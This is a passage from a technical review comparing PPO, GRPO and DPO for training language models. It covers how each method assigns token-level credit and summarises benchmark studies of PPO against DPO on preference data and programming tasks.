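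### PPO: credit through the critic

PPO's critic has to predict the value of an unfinished solution. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty, the true value is the probability that the policy will finish the solution correctly. Suppose this is 0.50 before step one, 0.55 after it and 0.60 after step two. In the correct solution, the value rises to 0.90 after step three and 0.95 after step four. In the wrong solution, it drops to 0.05 after step three, when the policy might still correct the error, and to 0 after step four.

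The most local way to assign credit is to give each step the change in value that it caused. Step three of the wrong solution then has an advantage of 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55, and no other step has an advantage below −0.05. PPO can also use the formula from the one-step example earlier, which subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward that the whole answer earned. Generalised advantage estimation covers both, and everything in between, with a setting $\lambda$ from 0 to 1:

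$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_\psi(x, y_{\le t}) - V_\psi(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the reward for token $t$ plus the change in predicted value, and the value after the last token is zero. With $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ counts. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value predicted before the token.

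The results for the wrong solution depend on both $\lambda$ and the critic. In the table, each step is one unit. The inaccurate critic's predictions keep rising despite the mistake, to 0.65 after step three and 0.70 after step four.

| Advantages in the wrong solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate critic, λ = 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.55 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
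| Accurate critic, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Inaccurate critic, λ = 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.70 |
| Inaccurate critic, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.70 |

PPO penalizes step three alone only if the critic is accurate and $\lambda$ is low. With the inaccurate critic and $\lambda = 0$, PPO rewards the mistake and penalizes the final step.

With $\lambda = 1$, the two correct opening steps receive almost as much blame as the mistake, but this evens out over many answers. After step two, 60% of answers end correctly and give that step an advantage of 0.45, while 40% fail and give it −0.55. The average is 0.05, which equals the change in value that step two caused. The average update is correct even if the critic is poor, because the critic's prediction does not depend on which token comes next. A poor critic only makes individual updates noisier.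 A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise but lets the critic's errors distort the average update.

$\lambda$ applies to each token, so small changes in it have a large effect in long answers. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 positions before the mistake receives 36% of the drop in value, and a token 100 positions before it receives 0.6%. At $\lambda = 1$, both tokens receive the full drop.

### How good are trained critics?

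Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the critics that PPO learns. They trained the mathematical model DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. To find the true value at each step of a solution, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times from that point and counted how often it succeeded. Few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value at the start of training, but the share gradually rose to 65%.

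The critic did worse at comparing alternatives. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point about as often as random guessing would. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the critic memorises common openings and fails to generalise to the more varied steps that follow.

Standard diagnostics did not reveal the problem. The critics' explained variance, the share of variation in values that their predictions capture, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic could score well on this measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which does not help it compare two continuations of the same solution.

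VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) drops the critic. It estimates the value at the start of each reasoning step by having the current policy finish the solution nine times and averaging the rewards. Every token in a step receives the change in estimated value across that step as its advantage. One problem gives $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model set $x$ to 4 when it should have set $f(x)$ to 4, and VinePPO gave this step an advantage of −0.6 and the later steps zero. But the estimates are rough. In another solution, two routine, correct steps received −0.3 and +0.4. With nine samples, the standard error of each value estimate can be up to 0.17, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

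VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO with both models tested, on MATH and on a set of easier school problems. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the training steps with the 1.1-billion-parameter model and about a third with the 7-billion one. Each step took longer because of the extra sampling, but total time still fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5, respectively. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than PPO at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better to new problems.

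The researchers attribute these gains to more accurate values, since they left PPO's other settings unchanged. But their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, which had worked best in their search, while VinePPO gives each step only its own change in value. The two methods therefore differ in the form of the advantage as well as the accuracy of the values. Both used the same reward function and trained on 64 solutions per question, but VinePPO also ran the checker on all the extra continuations it used to estimate values.

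### GRPO: the same credit for every token

GRPO does not locate the mistake, because every token in an answer receives the same advantage. For groups of four, the advantages are:

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
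| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

All five steps of the wrong ticket solution receive −0.58 if that solution is one of three failures and −1.73 if it is the only failure, so the correct opening steps get the same penalty as the mistake.

However, if all four answers in the group begin with the same two steps, the correct answer raises the probability of those steps while the wrong ones lower it. These effects cancel because the advantages in a group add up to zero. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the sum is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 0, apart from rounding. The cancellation is exact only if every token has the same weight in the loss and the clip is inactive. The original GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so the weights differ when the answers have different lengths.

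If only some of the answers share an opening, its credit depends on how they did compared with the rest of the group. When $m$ answers share the opening, the total advantage on each of its tokens is

$$m \times \frac{\text{mean reward of those } m \text{ answers} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Suppose our correct and wrong solutions share their first two steps, and no other answer in the group starts that way. Half of the answers with that opening succeed. If the group's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, that success rate is above the group average of one quarter, and the opening receives a total of 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the success rate is below the average of three quarters, and the same opening receives 0.58 − 1.73 = −1.15.

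GRPO therefore roughly estimates the opening's value from very few answers. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average over many groups would be proportional to the true change in value, as it is for PPO with $\lambda = 1$. GRPO can learn which steps matter even with uniform credit, but it needs many answers to separate good steps from bad ones that happen to appear in the same solution.

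### How the standard deviation weights problems by difficulty

GRPO also gives some problems more weight than others. The formula by Wu and colleagues multiplies the contrast between correct and wrong answers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers. This multiplier is largest when half the answers are correct. When all the rewards are equal, it is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. Implementations add a small constant to the advantage's denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.

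Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that without division by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$. In a group of eight with one correct answer, the multiplier is 66% of its maximum with the division and 44% without it. In a group of 64 with one correct answer, the figures are 25% and 6%. The division thus gives very hard and very easy problems more weight relative to those of middling difficulty. Using the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that the division raises the two extremes' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

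With large groups, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over problems, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a problem. Without the division, it would maximise the average of $p$. The division makes raising a success rate from 1% to 2% count about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the developer wants. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with a single adjustable success rate, and found that GRPO improved on the hardest problems while the version without the division stalled. The simulation did not involve a language model, so it does not show how progress on one problem affects another.

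*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the weighting as a bias and removes it, along with the division by answer length, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, adds that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. The risk is greater with a reward model than with a program that gives only 1 or 0. If a reward model scores four answers 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.00, GRPO gives them the same advantages as scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the 0.01 difference may be pure noise.

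The division can also change the final policy, as the calculations in the previous section suggested. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tests this with a reward that includes a bonus for diverse answers. The calculations predict that the division moves an answer's final probability by up to 0.19. After training with groups of four and eight answers, a 9-billion-parameter model's probabilities were within 0.01 of those predictions.

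Groups with equal rewards are common. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. For the large problem set, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of all groups of eight would contribute nothing. One remedy is to choose problems that the model solves about half the time. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, did this with a small predictor of success. With the standard learning rate, it increased the share of groups with mixed results by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting. Accuracy rose in only some settings, and not where the share grew most. This selection helped mainly when the model would probably fail the available problems, because it then moved training towards easier ones.

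### DPO: equal credit after the answers diverge

For a pair with a margin of $m = \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l)$ between the implicit rewards, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ falls from about 0.88 at a margin of −2 to 0.5 at zero and about 0.12 at 2. It applies to the pair as a whole, and every token in both answers has the same weight within the pair.

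Suppose the correct ticket solution is the chosen answer and the wrong one is the rejected answer. Steps one and two contribute identical terms to both sums, so these terms cancel even if the answers have different lengths, and DPO neither rewards nor penalises those steps. Training raises the log-probability of every token in steps three to five of the correct solution and lowers that of every token in steps three to five of the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, the weight on each of these tokens is 0.05. DPO therefore penalises the valid arithmetic in steps four and five of the wrong solution as heavily as the mistake.

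The probability of the shared opening can still change, since the same network parameters produce all the tokens. The loss for this pair does not constrain that probability. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) show in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same factor leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If training halved the probability of the first two steps, both solutions would become half as likely and the loss would stay the same.

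Kazemnejad and colleagues describe a known failure of DPO in which the correct and wrong answers both become less likely, but the wrong one's probability falls faster. The margin between them grows, even though the model becomes less likely to write the correct solution. This matters most when the two answers are nearly identical, as is common in mathematics. For their comparison, they used DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

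### Does DPO learn token-level credit anyway?

Although DPO gives all the differing tokens in a pair the same weight, the trained policy might still distinguish between them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that it does. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own share, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They prove that for an optimal policy $\pi^*$, this share equals

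$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<t}),$$

where $V^*$ is the reward that the optimal policy can still expect, less the KL penalty it will incur. This is the same kind of quantity that an accurate critic gives PPO with $\lambda = 0$, calculated for the optimal policy instead of the current one. A perfectly trained DPO model would then contain a token-by-token account of what made an answer good.

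Such credit could arise from comparing many pairs. Training pushes phrases that are equally common in chosen and rejected answers up in some pairs and down in others, but it mostly pushes down a typical mistake, which appears mainly in rejected answers. A single pair is not enough, because if the total margin between the two ticket solutions is 2, the loss is the same whether the whole margin comes from step three or is split equally among steps three, four and five. Distinguishing these cases requires other pairs, such as one with a sound step three and a faulty step four. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how closely the learned credit matches the true credit.

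Their direct evidence is an example from Pythia 2.8B, which they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about an offer for an entry-level job with a salary of 38,000. They changed its summary to describe a management position with a salary of 250,000. The trained model's implicit reward was lower on the words that contained these errors and changed little elsewhere. They describe this as a qualitative observation and call for larger studies.

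A separate experiment tested whether the token-level scores could guide a search. The model used beam search, keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step instead of just one. This raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, which is consistent with the theory. With more than five, answers became extremely long and the win rate fell. The policy's probabilities evidently contain useful information about unfinished answers, but beam search can also help a model that has not learned correct credit for each token.

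*Se-DPO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO with learned token weights, tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during training. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. In a separate run, the overlap for the method's own learned weights between early and final training was 33.6%, compared with 20% for random selection. Which tokens appear important therefore depends heavily on when training stops. A changing ranking is not necessarily wrong, since the policy changes too, but it makes a single snapshot of token credit in a trained model less convincing.

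Singh and colleagues tested a similar log-probability ratio as an extra token-level reward in GRPO. They took the part of the reward's update that differs from reweighting whole answers and measured its cosine similarity to an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The similarity was −0.01, so this part of the update was almost unrelated to the estimated direction. This is only indirect evidence about DPO, because the test used GRPO updates on mathematics problems.

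### Do step-level rewards improve GRPO?

If GRPO's uniform credit is wasteful, rewarding individual steps should help it. Singh and colleagues tested such rewards, called dense or process rewards, in 1,668 training runs, mainly on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their main version works much like VinePPO. It cuts each solution into six segments, has the policy finish the solution several times from each cut and uses the success rate as the value. It then adds the change in value across each segment to GRPO's usual advantage. In the ticket example, with a group of rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and the accurate values above, the wrong solution's usual advantage is −0.58 and the value changes by −0.55 across step three. Step three would therefore receive −1.13, while steps one and two would each receive −0.53.

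After an equal number of updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 percentage points more accurate with this dense reward, using four continuations from each cut, than with standard GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated. With the same token budget, the dense-reward version made only 50 updates to standard GRPO's 584 and ended 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because generating tokens in large batches takes less time than training on them.

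Using fewer continuations reduced the deficit but did not eliminate it. With one continuation from each cut, the deficit was 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time. The team then allowed longer solutions and trained four dense-reward versions for as long as standard GRPO. The two closest, a single-continuation version and one modelled on VinePPO, were each 1.1 points behind, though the difference was not statistically significant for the single-continuation version.

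A learned critic doesn't require extra continuations. Singh and colleagues fitted a simple one to the policy's internal activations. Subtracting its predictions from the final reward raised accuracy by 0.7 points with the same number of tokens. But fitting the critic took time, and with the same training time the model was 0.7 points behind standard GRPO. Using the changes in predicted value as credit gave no gain, even with the same number of tokens.

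Putting more weight on the dense reward worsened the results. In another set of runs, a high weight led to a score 12.4 points below standard GRPO after the same number of updates. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the reward still pointed in almost exactly the right direction on fresh samples, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The policy also moved about 30 times as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as it did with a low weight. The researchers think this is consistent with over-optimisation. Accurate credit on each batch evidently doesn't ensure good results if the policy moves too far.

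These findings seem to contradict VinePPO's large time savings, but the two studies used different baselines and training methods. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured time savings against PPO, which has to train a large critic, while standard GRPO doesn't train one. They also used nine continuations at every reasoning step, a KL penalty and models already fine-tuned on the task. In a smaller sweep of 43 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Singh and colleagues again found no dense-reward setting that beat the average gain from standard GRPO. However, their main experiments limited solutions to 768 tokens. The results may not carry over to much longer solutions, where a single final reward has to cover many more steps but each continuation also takes more compute.

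## Does PPO or DPO do better on the same preference pairs?

PPO outperformed DPO in the two main controlled studies, both from 2024. In the study that matched the preference pairs more closely, PPO led by less than one point on an average of 11 benchmarks. In the other, PPO led by a wide margin on programming problems, but the two algorithms did not learn from the same programs.

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO did better than PPO, and *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) still cites that result. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues noted that DPO models often led academic benchmarks, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had built ChatGPT and Claude with PPO. They asked whether PPO could perform much better in academic research than it had so far.

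### Five datasets and one 13-billion-parameter model

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, on five sets of preference pairs. The StackExchange labels come from votes on a question-and-answer website, and the Chatbot Arena labels come from volunteers who compared two chatbots. Human annotators labelled HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and language models labelled Nectar and UltraFeedback. Chatbot Arena had 20,465 pairs, and the other sets had 60,908 each. The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories, and the average gives each category equal weight. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

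| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Reasoning | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | +5.4 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
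| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +1.3 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

In the two remaining categories, factual knowledge and instruction following, the mean differences were only −0.1 and +0.1.

Coding is the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding, the DPO models averaged 43.5 and the PPO models averaged 46.4, so more than half of PPO's lead comes from DPO lowering the score. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their choices cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO averaged slightly lower than DPO in safety. PPO trailed DPO in truthfulness, and more than half of that gap comes from Nectar, where DPO raised the score by 11.5 points and PPO by 3.5.

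If PPO moved less far from the starting model than DPO, possibly because of the different values of $\beta$, that would explain only some of these results. It could explain why PPO lost less where training on the pairs was harmful and gained less truthfulness where it was useful. But on UltraFeedback, PPO gained more than DPO in truthfulness and instruction following, and on Nectar, PPO improved on the starting model's reasoning while DPO fell below it.

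Ivison and colleagues observed that PPO-trained models were far more likely than DPO-trained models to work through reasoning and math problems step by step, even when the prompt had no worked example. They suggest that this explains PPO's higher reasoning scores, but they did not test it, for instance by making the DPO models reason step by step too. PPO models also scored 3.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of another model. Part of that lead may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences, since GPT-4 also supplied the UltraFeedback labels.

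The team reports that PPO's average lead is statistically significant (p < 0.05). A test on the five dataset averages gives a p-value of about 0.04. Such a test accounts for variation between datasets but not between repeated runs on the same dataset, which may not be small. The same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scores 62.2 in the paper's main comparison and 61.7 in its test of batch sizes, a half-point gap that is most of PPO's average lead.

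Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3 8B, using the same settings. PPO again did better overall, scoring 64.9 to DPO's 64.1, although a sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses the order. PPO's lead was similar in size to its lead with the first model but came from different skills. It was 5.6 points ahead in instruction following and only 0.3 ahead in coding. Both algorithms left the model slightly worse at reasoning and coding than it had been before.

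### The dataset mattered more than the algorithm

Moving from the worst of the five datasets to the best raised the average score by 6.3 points with both DPO and PPO, while changing the algorithm never moved it by more than 1.2. The datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms. Even a small change to the labels could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. UltraFeedback has an overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Using the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score to pick the chosen and rejected answers raised the DPO model's score by 0.7 points.

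*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, says this study found an 8% improvement from better data and a 2.5% improvement from PPO. These figures are not comparable, because the first is the gain over the starting model in the two categories that improved most, and the second is PPO's largest advantage over DPO in mathematics. The review also says Ivison and colleagues showed that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. But in their results, PPO led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, and its lead was no larger on any other.

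Later research supports the importance of data, at least for DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared public datasets using the same DPO training procedure and found that a mixture selected for quality did better than larger individual datasets. Researchers disagree about which property of the data matters. Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on answers that came only from strong, middling or weak models, and the averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They concluded that good labels matter more than good answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds instead that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the rejected answers matter less. The two results may be compatible, because in Ivison's test the chosen and rejected answers became stronger or weaker together, which could also have changed how easy they were to tell apart.

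### Dialogue and competitive programming

Xu and colleagues ran a comparison closer to the Ivison design on HH-RLHF, using Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 100 test prompts in both orders, and conflicting judgments counted as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. If the two models were equally likely to win each untied comparison, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human judges also favored PPO, 45 to 29 with 26 ties, but GPT-4 agreed with them only 60% of the time.

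An OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scored the starting model at 0.532, DPO at 0.611 and PPO at 0.718. Iterative DPO, which trained on the model's own answers, reached 0.678. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate safety labels, PPO's answers were again more helpful than DPO's.

The gaps were much larger in programming. APPS and CodeContests are collections of competition problems that come with test cases, so a program can check whether a solution works. For PPO, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward of 10 if a solution passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO needs pairs, which these datasets do not have, so Xu and colleagues had to build them:

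- On CodeContests, offline DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset.
- On APPS, they used only iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the test cases sorted them into correct and incorrect ones. If none was correct, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen answer.

For 10@1k, the main measure on CodeContests, a model writes 1,000 programs for each problem. These are checked on the public tests, and ten are submitted to the hidden tests. The starting model, a fine-tuned Code Llama with 34 billion parameters, solved 15.2% of the test-set problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and offline DPO to 0%. The best earlier result was 16.4%, from DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

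On APPS, PPO's advantage depended on model size. The table shows the share of introductory problems for which at least one of five programs was correct.

| Code Llama size | Starting model | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size, but with the smallest model it did no better than leaving the model alone.

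### Why did DPO collapse?

After one pass over the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model often wrote meaningless fragments of code, probably because it had not written either program in a pair. DPO can make both programs less likely, as in the failure that Kazemnejad and colleagues describe, and nothing in its loss stops the lost probability from going to nonsense. PPO would generate some of that nonsense during training, give it a reward of 0 and make it less likely. The labels make the problem worse because they always favour the correct program, so DPO has no finite optimum and keeps widening the gap between the two programs' implicit rewards for as long as training lasts.

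A test on APPS supports this explanation. Xu and colleagues started DPO from two versions of Code Llama 13B. DPO reached an average pass rate of 0.24% from the pretrained model, whose programs were less like those in the pairs, and 12.8% from a version fine-tuned for the task. PPO reached 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two models, so it depended much less on the starting point.

Unfamiliar programs can't fully explain why DPO made the model worse, because iterative DPO did too, even though it trained partly on the model's own code. The way the pairs were built may have contributed. When all five attempts failed, the chosen program came from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, so the two differed in style as well as correctness. DPO could then favor the chosen program by moving the model away from its own coding style. Such pairs may have been common, since the largest starting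 model solved only 10.1% of interview-level test problems in five attempts, although it may have done better on the training problems. The study did not test whether the way the pairs were built contributed to the decline.

These programming results provide little evidence about how the loss affects performance on identical preference pairs. Both algorithms used the same kind of check, but PPO was trained with a check of every program it wrote, while offline DPO was trained only on a fixed set. The results do show that DPO can fail badly when developers convert a set of correct and incorrect solutions directly into pairs.

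### How much depends on the implementation?

Xu and colleagues also measured how much three additions contributed to PPO's success. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second increases the batch size from 64 answers to 512. The third slowly updates the reference model towards the policy, using a moving average of the policy's parameters, instead of keeping it frozen. The table shows the results as each is added in turn. The dialogue column gives the OpenAssistant score on HH-RLHF, and the other columns give the share of APPS problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved in five attempts.

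| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + larger batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 0.678 |

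On introductory problems, basic PPO cut the pass rate by more than half and ended 16 points behind iterative DPO, so testing only basic PPO would have reversed the ranking. In dialogue, even basic PPO beat both forms of DPO, and the three additions hardly mattered. They probably matter more in programming because most programs for a hard problem earn a reward of 0, so a batch of 64 may contain very few successes to learn from, whereas the reward model used in dialogue gives every answer an informative score.

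The moving reference model also changes the objective, because the KL penalty now limits how quickly the policy moves but not how far it can eventually get from the starting model. Xu and colleagues say that a fixed reference can keep the policy too close to the starting model on difficult tasks. With a moving reference, PPO no longer has the same theoretical optimum as DPO, so some of its final lead comes from a looser constraint.

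DPO received less tuning than PPO in this study. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's learning rate and tried several batch sizes. In a later check on HH-RLHF and APPS, they also varied $\beta$ between 0.05 and 0.2, with little effect. Ivison and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found that 0.01 worked best, which is below Xu and colleagues' range. Xu and colleagues ran PPO for five passes over the dialogue prompts and 16 over the programming problems, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. They ran DPO for two passes on dialogue and one on programming. If they had selected DPO checkpoints in the same way, with the starting model as an option, the CodeContests score would have been very unlikely to drop to zero. The 0.0% therefore shows how DPO can fail without that check, and a careful developer would not have released that model.

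Ivison and colleagues treated the algorithms more evenly. In pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they tried three learning rates and three values of $\beta$ for DPO. For PPO, they tried four values of $\beta$, several batch arrangements and up to three passes over the prompts, and some of these settings made training collapse. They then used the chosen settings on all five datasets. Their PPO normalised the advantages but lacked the other two additions, since it kept a batch size of 64 and a fixed reference model. Xu and colleagues advise using all three in their slides for ICML 2024. Ivison's PPO might therefore have gained more from further tuning, although the dialogue column above suggests the gain would be small on ordinary preference data.

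PPO also had more computing time. On UltraFeedback, training the 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO took three days and training the reward model took about ten hours, while DPO took nine hours. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO's usual compute at four to eight times DPO's. Ivison and colleagues cut PPO's training from 60 hours to 12 by sampling answers to 512 prompts at once while still updating the model on 64 at a time. But some answers were then slightly out of date when the model learned from them, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, which removed nearly all of PPO's lead over DPO, which scored 61.0.

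The effect of the new answers that PPO generates, about 61,000 on UltraFeedback, is harder to separate from the effect of the algorithm. In the programming study, PPO made 16 passes and so generated at least 16 new programs per problem, each with its own test result, while iterative DPO sampled five per problem in each round. Neither study gave DPO the same number of scored answers as PPO, so their results don't show how much of PPO's lead comes from its loss.

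### Do later comparisons agree?

HH-RLHF is the best check because several teams have used it, but their results conflict. PPO clearly beat DPO on the OpenAssistant score in the Xu study and matched it in the Ivison study. *MA-RLHF* (2024) compared the two algorithms on Gemma-2B, using the same data split for both. DPO did better than PPO on HH-RLHF but no better on a summarisation dataset. The paper's main contribution is a version of PPO that treats several tokens as one action, and this version beat DPO on both datasets.

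Tuning may explain part of the conflict. The two teams that set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.01 on HH-RLHF found that it matched or beat PPO, while the team that set it to 0.1 found that it did worse. The three studies also used different models, learning rates and measures, so the link to $\beta$ is only suggestive.

The quality of the PPO baseline varies just as much. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared PPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a simpler on-policy algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and measures each answer's reward against the average reward of the others. RLOO's win rate was 10.3 points higher than PPO's on summaries, and on HH-RLHF it was 14.5 points higher with one model and 32.1 with another. But *MA-RLHF* found RLOO and PPO about equal on summaries. Because the gap between two on-policy algorithms varies so much across studies, a single PPO run is weak evidence about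 on-policy training in general.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a much larger model, training Llama 3.1 70B with PPO, RLOO and three versions of DPO. No version of DPO did better than PPO. However, the comparison was not closely matched, because the reward model had also learned from separate helpfulness ratings and PPO ran for two rounds, the second starting from the best checkpoint of the first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced a new Nvidia dataset, used RLOO and cited the earlier comparison, in which RLOO had done substantially better than both PPO and DPO. An earlier Nvidia paper, *HelpSteer2* (2024), had reported PPO ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but not on every measure.

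Few researchers have repeated the comparison on shared pairs since then. *TaP* (2025) trained PPO and DPO from twelve starting checkpoints, but it used one half of each dataset for the reward models and the other for PPO and DPO, so DPO and the reward models learned from different labels. Reviews and textbooks mostly restate the 2024 results. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites the Xu and Ivison studies for the claim that PPO can beat DPO when well tuned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a more cautious claim, based on two 2024 studies, that PPO is "competitive or stronger" on difficult tasks, given careful tuning and on-policy sampling. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reprints the GPT-4 comparison on HH-RLHF.

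*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one model towards a preference and another against it, then uses the difference between their parameters as a direction for steering a model. The resulting models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better with PPO than with DPO, but the PPO models tended to be too cautious. The researchers repeated the training of Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds and measured how similar the directions were, where 1 means identical. For helpfulness, the similarity was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO, probably, they say, because PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward. PPO's benchmark scores may not vary as widely, since models with different parameters can behave alike. Still, the result means that repeated runs matter more for PPO, which is a further reason for caution about the main 2024 comparisons, since they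 report a single score for each algorithm and setting.

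## How does GRPO compare when the reward is the same?

In most studies that gave the algorithms the same reward, GRPO matched or beat PPO and DPO. Its lead over PPO is usually small, and some of the evidence for it is contradictory. Its lead over DPO is larger, but the studies with clear scores trained DPO on a fixed set of answers and GRPO on newly generated ones.

### A benchmark of seventeen algorithms

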